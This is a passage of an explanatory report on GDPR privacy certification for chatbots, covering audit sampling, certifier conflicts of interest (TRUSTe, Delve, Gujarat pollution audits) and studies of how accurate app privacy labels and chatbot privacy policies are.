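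The audit team first checks that the documents exist, are complete, and have dates or version numbers. It also checks that the data protection officer is qualified, because much of the evidence comes from that person. Europrivacy's guidelines for applicants (2024) list the documents to supply and include a sample of the officer's statement.

The scheme recommends that auditors then use documents, interviews, direct observation and tests, in that order. They may change the order but must gather enough evidence to reach a conclusion with high confidence. Interviews are compulsory, but auditors run technical tests only where they consider them relevant. They visit the company only when there is a clear need, and the lead auditor sends the plan at least two weeks beforehand. Resillion divides the audit into two stages and reports its findings after each.

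To check deletion at Wren, the auditor would read the policy promising to erase chats within 30 days and interview an engineer about how the system does this. The auditor could then watch the engineer delete a chat. For a test, the auditor would open several accounts, send messages, delete them, and search the databases, backups and training copies a month later. If the monthly training job copied new chats before the deletion command reached them, probably only the test would find the leftover copies, even if the policy's writers and the engineer were sincere.

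If nobody has asked a service to delete their data, the auditor may review its written rules or test the procedure instead. A new chatbot could therefore pass the erasure part of the audit without having erased a real user's data.

### How many deletion requests to check

Suppose Wren received 40,000 deletion requests last year and 2 percent of them failed, so 800 people's chats are still stored when they think they were deleted. The auditor picks 30 requests at random and checks what happened to each. Each has a 98 percent chance of having succeeded, so the chance that the auditor finds no failures is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent.

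To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs a sample of size n for which 0.98^n is no more than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The required sample is 149 requests. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate sample size, so a system that fails once in a thousand requests needs a sample of about 3,000.

Europrivacy allows two kinds of sample. In a judgement sample, the auditor chooses the items, with at least one for each digit in the total and never fewer than three. Since 40,000 has five digits, five requests would be enough. In a statistical sample, the auditor should by default aim for 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. The usual formula then gives 381 requests, if the auditor cautiously assumes that half of the 40,000 might fail.

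| Requests checked | Where the number comes from | Chance of finding no failure, if 2% fail and the choice is random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Minimum judgement sample | 90% |
| 30 | A common-sense small sample | 55% |
| 149 | 95% chance of finding a failure | 5% |
| 381 | Statistical sample, cautious assumption | 0.05% |

The default for statistical samples is less strict than it looks. If the auditor assumes that only about 2 percent of requests fail, the same formula gives a sample of just over 30. The 5-point margin is then wider than the assumed failure rate, so the auditor can't use the result to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

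A judgement sample can do better than the table suggests, because auditors don't have to choose at random. An auditor who knows where such systems fail might pick users who sent voice messages or who cancelled a subscription on the same day. Five well-chosen requests could reveal more than 30 random ones, although they can't show how common a failure is.

Either kind of sample can include only requests on the list it comes from, so the auditor can't select a request that the app lost before logging. A ticket marked "completed" shows only that somebody closed it, so the auditor still has to look for the data.

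### Findings, corrections and the decision

The auditor records each unmet requirement as a major or minor fault. Any breach of the company's legal obligations under the GDPR is major, so Wren's training on sensitive messages without explicit consent is clearly a major fault. Version 82 requires the company to confirm that it has received each request, so a missing acknowledgement in the request log might be a minor fault. A single failed deletion in a sample is harder to classify. It is major if the rule is read literally, but an auditor might decide that the procedure works and treat the failure as an isolated error.

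The certification body can't issue a certificate while a major fault is open or while more than five minor ones await verification. Europrivacy gives companies up to six months to make corrections. Resillion gives them one month for major faults and three for minor ones, though it can leave up to five minor faults until the next audit. The auditor may explain what is missing but not how to fix it, because that would be consultancy.

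Wren's company would have only a month to add a consent switch for training that is off by default, and to keep sensitive messages out of the training data unless the user turns it on. Nobody can reliably pick out every sensitive message, so in practice the company would have to exclude all the chats of users who had not agreed. It might find it easier to remove training from the scope, since the certification body can change the scope during the audit. A company that started with the ambitious proposal could therefore end up with the account-only certificate, especially if it has already announced that a seal is coming.

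Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. At Resillion, a reviewer reads the assessment, the findings and the auditor's recommendation. This review can catch a weak argument or a gap in the evidence. But the reviewer works for the same certification body and doesn't normally repeat the tests, so a false record that looks complete may well go unnoticed. Before issuing the certificate, the body must inform the data protection authority, which can order it not to issue it.

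The certification body then enters the certificate in Europrivacy's public registry. The entry should describe the target of evaluation and any exclusions, list the evaluation methods, and summarise the results, so readers should be able to see whether the auditor ran technical tests or only reviewed documents. The certification body keeps ownership of the full report, which users don't normally see.

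### After the certificate

The certification body must carry out one surveillance audit within 12 months, another within 24, and a renewal audit within 36. Surveillance audits focus on earlier faults, complaints, changes to the processing, and whether the company still respects users' rights, rather than repeating every check.

Between audits, the company must promptly report any change that could affect its compliance, as well as incidents such as data breaches. If Wren began training on voice messages in the eighth month, the company would have to tell the certification body then. If it did not report it, the auditor might not notice the change until the twelfth month.

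A major fault leads to suspension, which normally lasts no more than six months. During that time, the certificate is invalid and the company must stop using the logo. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. Europrivacy's owner can also suspend or withdraw a certificate when it has evidence of a major fault and the certification body is slow to act. A company can also ask for a suspension, for up to six months at Resillion, which could be useful during a major redesign.

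### What is hard to audit in a language model

A trained model doesn't store one person's messages as a separate record, but its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, may still let it repeat an unusual phrase or a phone number from them. When a Wren user deletes her chats, the company can clear its databases without changing the model. The evidence version 60 suggests for erasure is procedures and records of past requests, which don't show what the model has kept.

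Europrivacy's *Complementary Contextual and Domain Specific Checks and Controls* (2024), the unapproved extra checks from version 60, came closer to addressing the problem. A company that claimed to have made data anonymous needed a study showing that nobody could reverse the process, single out a person, link records to them or infer facts about them. The suggested tests included attempts to undo the anonymisation. The AI checks required an impact assessment, regular risk reviews and, for companies that provided the AI themselves, records of how they chose or developed the algorithm. None of these checks required the auditor to test what a model had memorised.

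For such a test, the company can plant invented sentences in the training data, and the auditor can then try to make the model repeat them. This test has the same sampling problem. If the model repeats a planted sentence once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Software can easily make that many attempts. But the auditor must know what to look for, and results with planted sentences give only indirect evidence about whether the model would repeat real users' messages.

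Frequent updates also make auditing difficult. Wren's model changes every month, so the company will release about 36 versions during a three-year certificate. The initial audit and two surveillance audits will coincide with only three of them. Version 82 requires the company to assess risks with a repeatable method, which would let it run the same check on every version. But the company decides whether a routine monthly update is worth reporting.

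Part of the evidence is also outside Wren's control. The American supplier trained the original model, probably on text from the web, before Wren's company was involved. The EDPS (2025), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, notes that AI systems often come from complex supply chains in which several organisations process personal data in different roles. The auditor can examine Wren's contract with the supplier, and Wren's company must arrange access to its contractors where the audit requires it. But a small customer has little power to insist on seeing how a large supplier trained its model. In version 60, for automated decisions that used another company's algorithm, the supplier's own documents on its audits and tests were enough.

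### Checking documents or checking outcomes

In its leaflet for companies, the EDPB promises "independent verification that your processes and safeguards are working effectively". Much of the audit at Wren establishes only that the company has written down its processes and can explain them. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors drift towards checking an organisation's systems of control because these are easier to audit than the work itself. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a policy exists, but finding out whether 40,000 deletions worked takes access to several databases and engineers' time. Relying on documents also makes it easier for a company to fabricate evidence.

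One argument for process audits comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that requiring companies to plan and manage their own risks makes most sense when outcomes are hard to measure and companies differ widely. Both conditions hold for chatbots. No test can measure whether Wren's interest in training outweighs its users' rights, so the auditor has to examine the reasoning. Passing a test in March also gives little evidence that the system will work in April, whereas a procedure with a responsible engineer and an automatic alarm may keep working all year. The EDPB also argues that certification helps companies adopt standardised measures that demonstrably improve compliance.

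An auditor can learn more about whether deleted chats remain in Wren's model by checking how the company trains each monthly version than by testing the model with thousands of prompts. If the company starts each version from the supplier's model and first removes deleted chats from the training copies, the next version will no longer contain them. If it builds each version on the previous one, they may stay in the weights indefinitely. The auditor can find out which method the company uses by reading the training code and logs.

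Technical proof also has limits. Some researchers want companies to support their claims with cryptographic or statistical evidence that outsiders can check without full access to the system. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that these methods simplify governance problems in ways that leave loopholes for dishonest developers and can lead to too much trust. For instance, proof that Wren trained on a particular file would not show that the people in the file had agreed to its use.

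The case for process audits is therefore strong for legal basis and for how a company builds its models, but weak for deletion, where the outcome is fairly easy to observe. An auditor could open 149 test accounts, delete their chats, and look for what remains in the databases and training copies. If 2 percent of deletions fail at random, this test has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure, without relying on the company's log. Since many software faults affect only one type of user, the accounts should vary in device, payment method and type of message. Europrivacy's rules already permit such a test but leave the decision to run one to the auditor.

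## How certifiers come to approve what they should refuse

The auditor who decides whether to open 149 test accounts at Wren works for a firm that Wren's company chose and pays. The test takes the firm several days, and the firm may lose the customer if the results are bad. If the auditor skips the test, users will probably never know, because a careless audit results in the same logo as a thorough one.

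### What a certifier gains by approving

Suppose a certification body charges 60,000 euros for a first audit and 20,000 for each of the two yearly checks that follow. Under Europrivacy's rules, the company owes the first fee even if it fails, so a body that refuses a certificate loses only the 40,000 euros for the later checks and probably the renewal fee. If exposure of an undeserved certificate would cost the body 400,000 euros in lost business, approving a bad applicant is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. These figures are invented and leave out professional pride, which surely restrains many auditors. But a certifier who thinks only about money will care mostly about the odds of getting caught, and those are low when users can't see what the auditor did.

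Applicants can also shop around, so strict certification bodies lose customers to lenient ones. If a weak application has a 20 percent chance of passing at any one body, and the bodies decide independently, a company willing to try five has a 67 percent chance of passing somewhere (1 − 0.8^5).

The companies that apply may also have worse privacy practices than average, a problem economists call adverse selection. A company with a lot to hide gains more from a cheap seal than one with a good reputation, so it has more reason to apply. A careful audit can correct for this by rejecting bad applicants. If the audit is lax, certified companies can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, and the seal then misleads users.

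### Edelman's test of website seals

In the 2000s, many American websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether these sites deserved the seal. He took roughly half a million popular sites from a US internet provider's traffic data and looked them up in SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

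| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBB privacy seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 | 284 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 3 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Bad sites to good ones | 1 to 17 | 1 to 39 | 1 to 95 |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In the notation used earlier, a seal is good news only if β, the share of bad providers that have it, is smaller than γ, the share of good ones. Here β was 50 out of 13,198, or 0.38 percent, and γ was 874 out of 516,183, or 0.17 percent. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

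odds that a site is bad, after seeing the seal = odds before × β/γ

Bad sites were about 2.2 times as likely as good sites to carry the seal (β/γ ≈ 2.2). A user who knew nothing about a site would have put the odds that it was bad at 1 to 39, and a well-informed user who noticed the seal should have raised them to about 1 to 17. Most sites with the seal were still fine, so the sensible response was to be a little more cautious, even though the seal was meant to reassure users.

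When an early version of the study circulated, TRUSTe (2006) disputed it, replying that on average 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But if bad sites apply much more often than good ones, a certifier can reject that many applicants, require changes from the rest, and still end up with members that are worse than average.

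A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and did not stop a site from sending its users hundreds of emails a week. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman argued that most users would side with SiteAdvisor where the two disagreed, and disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. Sites with the seal also tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail an automatic test. When he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, the association was about half as strong in his statistical model but still significant. "Twice as likely" therefore probably overstates the gap between comparable sites.

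The study can't establish whether bad sites were more eager to apply or TRUSTe was worse at spotting them, but Edelman collected evidence that TRUSTe did little checking of its own. It relied mainly on sites' assessments of themselves and on complaints from users. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to demand a change, withdraw a seal or inspect a site in person. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later established that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its own privacy policy.

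Edelman argues that a seal like this survives because many users are slow to learn to ignore it, or never do. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and less reputable ones could later benefit from the reputation those members had given the seal. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4 percent were untrustworthy. (This is lower than 5.4 percent apparently because it covers all members, not only those in the sample of popular sites.) The trend is suggestive, but Edelman had to assume that a site's past conduct resembled its conduct at the time of the study.

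The privacy seal of the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of local business organisations, did better. BBB also charged the companies it judged, at similar rates, so neither the fees nor who paid them explains the difference. The difference was in the checking. Applicants had to belong to a local BBB chapter and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and local staff knew the businesses near them. The result is shaky, though, because the sample included only 287 BBB-certified sites, of which three were untrustworthy. If these sites had been no better than others, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The careful approach was also slow. BBB issued only 631 of these certificates, built up a backlog and then closed the programme to new applicants.

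### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

In 1999 the FTC recommended private seals as an alternative to broad privacy regulation. In November 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe, the best-known seal provider, which according to the FTC advertised itself as "the #1 privacy brand". TRUSTe stated on its website that it recertified every member each year, but the FTC alleged that the company had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let members keep describing it as a non-profit in their privacy policies after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

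TRUSTe settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, stop misrepresenting its certification process, and keep detailed records for ten years of its separate work certifying children's services. The payment was less than $200 for each skipped review, far below the top annual fee. The potential penalty for future violations was larger, at up to $16,000 for any breach of the order.

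The FTC's complaint alleged that TRUSTe had broken a promise, not that the sites it certified were bad. If TRUSTe had promised reviews only "from time to time", the FTC would have had much less to charge it with. The alleged failures went on for about seven years. Users could not have detected them from a member's website, because the seal looked the same whether or not anyone had reviewed the site that year.

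### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 by two students who dropped out of MIT, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and GDPR compliance. It promises to do in days what usually takes months. In January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers. Several AI companies are or were customers, including Lovable, whose product writes software from plain-language requests, and Wispr Flow, a dictation service. Outside firms, not Delve, sign the audits, and the main question in the affair is how much auditing those firms did.

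In December 2025 an anonymous email warned several hundred customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to anyone online, and alleged that the reports were fraudulent. On 18 March 2026 an employee of one of those customers published an analysis of the files under the pseudonym DeepDelver.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001 certification. One clumsy sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. DeepDelver concluded that only the customer's name, signature, short description and two diagrams changed between reports. The count supports a weaker conclusion, that nearly all the reports came from the same template. Companies have innocent reasons to start from a template when they describe their security.

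The auditors' findings are much harder to explain innocently. DeepDelver found 259 Type 2 reports, each on how controls had worked over three months. In every one, the auditor had been unable to test the same four controls because the company had had no security incidents or cyber incidents, made no significant changes to key staff and lost no customers. Even if each company had a 98 percent chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.98^259, or about half a percent. The sentence about security incidents was also missing the same word in all 259 reports.

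DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some draft reports already contained the auditor's tests and favourable conclusion while they still had blanks where the customer was supposed to describe its systems. Where DeepDelver could compare a customer's final report with the draft, the only change was the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99 percent of recent customers went to two audit firms, which operated from India behind US addresses. The text comparison didn't cover the 81 ISO forms, so the evidence about those is weaker.

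DeepDelver's account also reflects badly on DeepDelver's own employer. The company accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that never took place. It adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. When Delve's software answered customers' security questions with false claims, the company kept quiet. It began to worry only when some larger customers asked for documents it didn't have, such as a penetration test report. If this is typical, many of Delve's customers wanted only a report that would close a sale, not an audit.

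Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the reports it linked to were "draft" versions, and that their audits remained valid. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the company argued on 20 March that its templates were only starting points, that compliance platforms commonly give clients a standard set of controls, and that customers could choose their own auditors. Kaushik later compared Delve to tax-preparation software, according to a timeline reposted by Infinity Compliance. On 3 April, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They also offered customers free re-audits, according to Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower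 a hacker*, a hostile account by a vendor of whistleblowing software.

The files can be genuine even if someone obtained them dishonestly. Delve confirmed the leak, and its defence is about what the drafts were for.

Less has been established about Delve than the headlines suggest. Wispr Flow audited itself after the story broke and found gaps between its policies and its practice, which shows that its paperwork was too flattering but not that anyone forged its audit. Lovable had already moved to a competitor in late 2025. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, removed Delve from its directory, but Delve's co-founder described this as a parting of ways. A lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to train AI, also names Delve as a defendant. In May, Chio (2026) still called the allegations unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*,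 although Chio runs a company that sells tools for assessing suppliers and had little commercial reason to go easy on Delve.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name, and would act against any members who had broken its standards. The AICPA also holds that audits that produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If the final reports were as alike as DeepDelver alleges, the template defence might help Delve, but it wouldn't help the accounting firms that signed them.

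Accounting firms in the US review one another's work, and the AICPA now advises these reviewers not to rely on a single SOC 2 file. Where they see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, they should compare several files, often about five. This is sensible, because a template is much easier to spot across several reports than in one. Each Delve customer had only its own report, which looked normal, and the pattern became visible only after hundreds of reports leaked. However, an accounting firm normally chooses and pays its own reviewer, so reviewers face the same incentive problem as the auditors they review.

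Business customers can protect themselves a little. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests that companies ask their compliance platform what the auditor can see and when, and check whether evidence exists for five to ten controls picked at random. A person deciding whether to dictate private notes into an app has no way to make these checks.

### The Gujarat experiment

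The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

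Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were altering results to protect clients. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

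The old reports were almost useless for telling which plants met the limit. If 59 percent of plants broke it, a plant picked at random had a 41 percent chance of meeting it. Auditors passed 93 percent of plants, so a pass raised that chance to 44 percent at most (41/93).

The experiment changed several things at once, including random assignment and repeat visits, so it can't show how much each one contributed. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined payment separately, using nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before. The study was observational, and factories that pay for their own inspections may differ in other ways, but its finding on payment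 is consistent with the experiment's results.

The lesson is harder to apply to chatbots for two reasons. First, another technician can put a probe into the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two honest lawyers may disagree about whether legitimate interest covers training on chats. Repeat checks would therefore work for confirming deletion and much less well for assessing legal basis. Second, Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas a chatbot company that drew a strict auditor in a lottery could withdraw its application and buy an ISO certificate instead. Random assignment in a voluntary scheme might drive away the companies it was meant to catch, which would make the seal more reliable but rarer.

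### What accreditation under the GDPR adds

Article 43 of the GDPR requires certification bodies to demonstrate their independence and expertise, show that their work creates no conflict of interest, and have procedures for withdrawing certificates and handling complaints. Accreditation lasts at most five years, and the regulator or the national accreditation body must revoke it if a certifier no longer meets these requirements.

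| What changed in Gujarat | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| A lottery assigned the auditor | The company chooses among the accredited bodies |
| A common pool paid a fixed fee | The company pays the body's own fees |
| Other technicians repeated some measurements | Regulators must review certificates periodically "where applicable", but the GDPR doesn't say how often or require them to repeat any tests |
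| Accurate auditors earned more | A careless body risks a fine and its accreditation |

The GDPR therefore keeps the arrangement that failed in Gujarat but adds supervision. No outside body was responsible for noticing that TRUSTe had missed 1,000 reviews. Under the GDPR, an accreditation body can ask a certifier for a list of the yearly checks due and compare it with those carried out. A certifier must also give the regulator its reasons before it issues a certificate, so the regulator has a chance to object.

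The conflict-of-interest rules would help less in a case like Delve's. Europrivacy requires applicants to disclose a consultant's help, but its rules don't stop the consultant from steering every client towards the most lenient auditor. Outsiders would also have little to compare, because the public registry holds summaries and the full reports stay private. A scheme's owner could compare the full reports itself, much as the AICPA now asks its reviewers to do.

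Under the GDPR, a regulator may also issue certificates itself. It wouldn't need the customer's next fee, but it might later hesitate to fine a company it had approved. Regulators also order some companies to hire outside assessors, but the company usually still pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest.

So few GDPR certificates exist that nobody could yet repeat Edelman's count for them. Repeat checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy, since regulators are already responsible for reviewing certificates and could rerun some of the auditor's tests when they do. Suppose a regulator rechecked one certificate in five, using the 149 test accounts that would catch a 2 percent deletion failure rate 95 percent of the time. A certifier that had approved a system with that failure rate would face a 19 percent chance of being caught, nearly double the 10 percent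 below which approving a bad applicant was profitable.

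## How accurate companies' own privacy declarations are

No consumer AI service is known to hold a GDPR certificate, so users depend mostly on what the companies say about themselves. A chatbot company usually publishes a privacy policy and, if it has a phone app, a privacy label in the app store. An American company may also certify itself under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly promising to follow certain rules for Europeans' data. No outsider has to check any of these statements against the company's systems before they are published.

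Researchers test companies' privacy declarations in two ways. The easier way is to compare two declarations, such as an app's label and its privacy policy, which software can do for hundreds of thousands of apps. If the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because both can leave out the same thing.

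Another way to check a declaration is to run the app, record the data it sends, and compare the recording with the declaration. If the phone sends the user's location to an advertising company and the declaration omits location, the declaration is wrong. But the recording covers only what the app did during the test, and it can't follow data past the first server that receives it, so finding no mismatch doesn't prove that the declaration is true.

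### Labels in the app stores

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google has required a similar "Data safety" section since July 2022. In both stores, the developer fills in a form about which data the app collects and why. Apple officially does not verify the answers. According to *KeyDroid* (2025), Google can often spot differences between the form and the app's behaviour and can remove the app. However, *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) notes that nobody checks the forms systematically at scale. *PrivPRISM* (2026) points out that a developer may even satisfy Google's rule on privacy policies with a working link to placeholder text.

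The main studies of label accuracy date from the labels' first years. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared Apple's privacy labels with apps' data flows. Software tapped through each app for three minutes on a modified iPhone while the researchers recorded the traffic, and a model inferred the purpose of each transfer. Of the 5,102 apps they could test fully, 3,423 (67 percent) had a label that didn't match the data flows. In 3,281 of these, the label left out data that the app sent. Wrong purposes were also common, including 347 cases in which developers gave "app functionality" as the reason for collecting data that they used for advertising.

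The 67 percent isn't a rate for the whole store, because the team picked apps whose code could access sensitive data or whose label already disagreed with the policy. For the apps it tested, the count is probably too low. Four students who explored a sample of apps by hand found 122 faults in the labels. The automatic system reported only 75, partly because it couldn't get past login screens, and about a tenth of those were false alarms.

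Xiao and colleagues also found 2,346 apps that sent undisclosed data even though their labels and policies agreed, so comparing only the documents would not have revealed the problem.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023) compared the privacy labels of 474,669 App Store apps with their privacy policies, using a language model to find statements about data collection in the policies. About 173,000 apps carried the label "Data Not Collected", but 97 percent of these had policies indicating that they did collect data.

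Some of the 97 percent of labels may still have been accurate, because developers often have one policy for their website and all their apps, and lawyers write it broadly to cover every eventuality. About 65 percent of the apps had a policy that resembled a template. Ali and colleagues don't assume that either the label or the policy is accurate. They cite a separate study of 1,759 iOS apps, in which 80 percent of those claiming to collect nothing contained at least one tracking library. Many of the labels were therefore probably wrong, though a library in the code doesn't always send data.

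Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023) found in *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* that at least 40 percent of Google Play apps with a privacy label had one that was inconsistent with their privacy policy. They gave more weight to cases where the label lists data, such as location, that the policy omits, because the policy is then incomplete. When the policy mentions location and the label doesn't, there may be an innocent reason. Google's Clock app, for example, reports collecting no location data, but it shares a policy with Google Maps.

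Such gaps were common in the details. The team classed 89 percent of apps as inconsistent in this way on location sharing. Yet only 5 percent of the apps that reported collecting data had a policy that didn't mention collection at all. Much of the 40 percent therefore seems to come from policies that are vaguer than the labels, so it is weak evidence that the labels omit anything.

### Chatbots and companion apps in 2026

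*What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 Android apps for mental health and coaching, including the companion apps Replika and Talkie. In 24 of them, the code contained at least one tracker that the privacy policy didn't name. Of the 20 apps the team could use beyond the login screen, 19 contacted such a tracker. Talkie contacted eight advertising services, and its policy named none of them.

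These figures are better evidence that the policies are uninformative than that they are false. The GDPR lets a company disclose only the categories of data recipients, so a policy that mentions "analytics providers" can be accurate without naming one. Encryption also prevented the team from seeing the content that 12 of the 20 apps sent.

Testers can read the content of the traffic that chatbot websites send. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 of these sites and searched the traffic for the phrase and for the account holder's name and email address, including coded versions. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable conversation text, including the question and parts of the answer, to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did on a page. All three companies' policies listed other recipients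 but omitted Clarity. Readers would reasonably assume such a list is complete, so it misleads them more than a policy that names no recipients. The policies of Claude and OpenRouter listed a broad set of the outside services used on their sites. In the chatbots' private modes, the team saw no conversation text or user identity reach any third party.

In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbots in *Penny for Your Prompts* and found leaks at half of them. The leaks often came from page titles. A chatbot usually gives each conversation a title that summarises the user's message, and many sites use it as the title of the web page. Advertising and analytics tools routinely read page titles, so they learn what the user asked about.

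| What trackers received | General chatbots (25) | Health, legal and education chatbots (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 |
| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 |
| Conversation content, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Both, at the same company | 8 | 7 |

The text that reached trackers included a test message about anxiety and trouble sleeping. Several companies stated in their privacy notices that they did not sell data or share it for targeted advertising, although advertising or analytics trackers were collecting conversation content on their sites. Whether those statements were false depends partly on what the trackers' owners did with the data, which a recording made in the user's browser doesn't show.

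The results also depend on how thoroughly the tester uses the site. In closer tests of nine chatbots, six leaked as soon as the user sent a message, and all nine leaked when the user opened an earlier chat. Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern US and accepted all tracking, so a European who refuses cookies may be exposed to less tracking.

### Promises about what happens on the server

Recordings of traffic can't test what a company promises about training, human review or deletion, because these happen after the first server receives the message. Outsiders usually have to rely on the companies' documents, as King and colleagues did in their study of six developers. They found statements about training on chats in the documents of five. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot that it might use conversations to "improve our services,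 including AI models". Their conclusion that all six train on chats by default therefore depends on the companies' own statements. It is still fairly safe, because a company has little reason to say it does something unpopular if it doesn't. A reassuring statement, such as a promise to delete chats within 30 days, is less credible.

Some privacy declarations are worded so loosely that no evidence could contradict them. Meta says it keeps information "as long as we need it", and several developers write that they "may" use data in particular ways. Such statements are accurate but give users almost no information. When a company spreads the facts across several documents, as OpenAI does, every sentence in its main policy can be accurate even though the policy omits what readers most need.

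*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot providers' privacy policies now expressly count chat transcripts, the AI's replies and users' feedback as personal data. But providers also limit where these policies apply. Anthropic's, for example, does not cover another company's app that runs on Claude when Anthropic handles the data only as that company's processor. Users of such an app have to rely on the app's own policy, which may not name the AI provider. In the study of mental health apps, 14 policies disclosed that an outside company's AI processed users' data, but only five named the company.

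### Certifying oneself under the Data Privacy Framework

The Data Privacy Framework lets American companies receive personal data from Europe if they promise to follow its principles, which cover matters such as notice, security and onward sharing. A company joins in four steps:

1. It adapts its privacy policy to the principles and names an independent body that will handle complaints free of charge.
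2. It verifies its own compliance, either through a self-assessment or by hiring an outside reviewer.
3. It applies to the US Department of Commerce and pays a yearly fee that depends on its revenue.
4. The department checks that the application and the policy are complete and adds the company to a public list. Only then may the company claim to take part.

The company must recertify every year. If it doesn't, the department removes it from the list. The company must then stop claiming to participate, but it must keep protecting any data it received as a participant and still holds. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can enforce the company's promise.

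The department's review checks paperwork, and most of the FTC's cases under the two earlier versions of the scheme were also about paperwork. In January 2014, twelve companies, including BitTorrent and three American football teams, settled charges that they had claimed to be currently certified under the first version, Safe Harbor, after their certifications had lapsed. The FTC could show that the claims were false by comparing them with the public list.

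Cases about what a company did with the data are rarer and much harder to build. In 2021 the FTC alleged that Flo, a period-tracking app, had sent users' health information to outside companies, including Facebook and Google, after promising to keep it private. The FTC also alleged that this broke the rules of Privacy Shield, the second version of the EU-US data transfer framework, and Flo settled.

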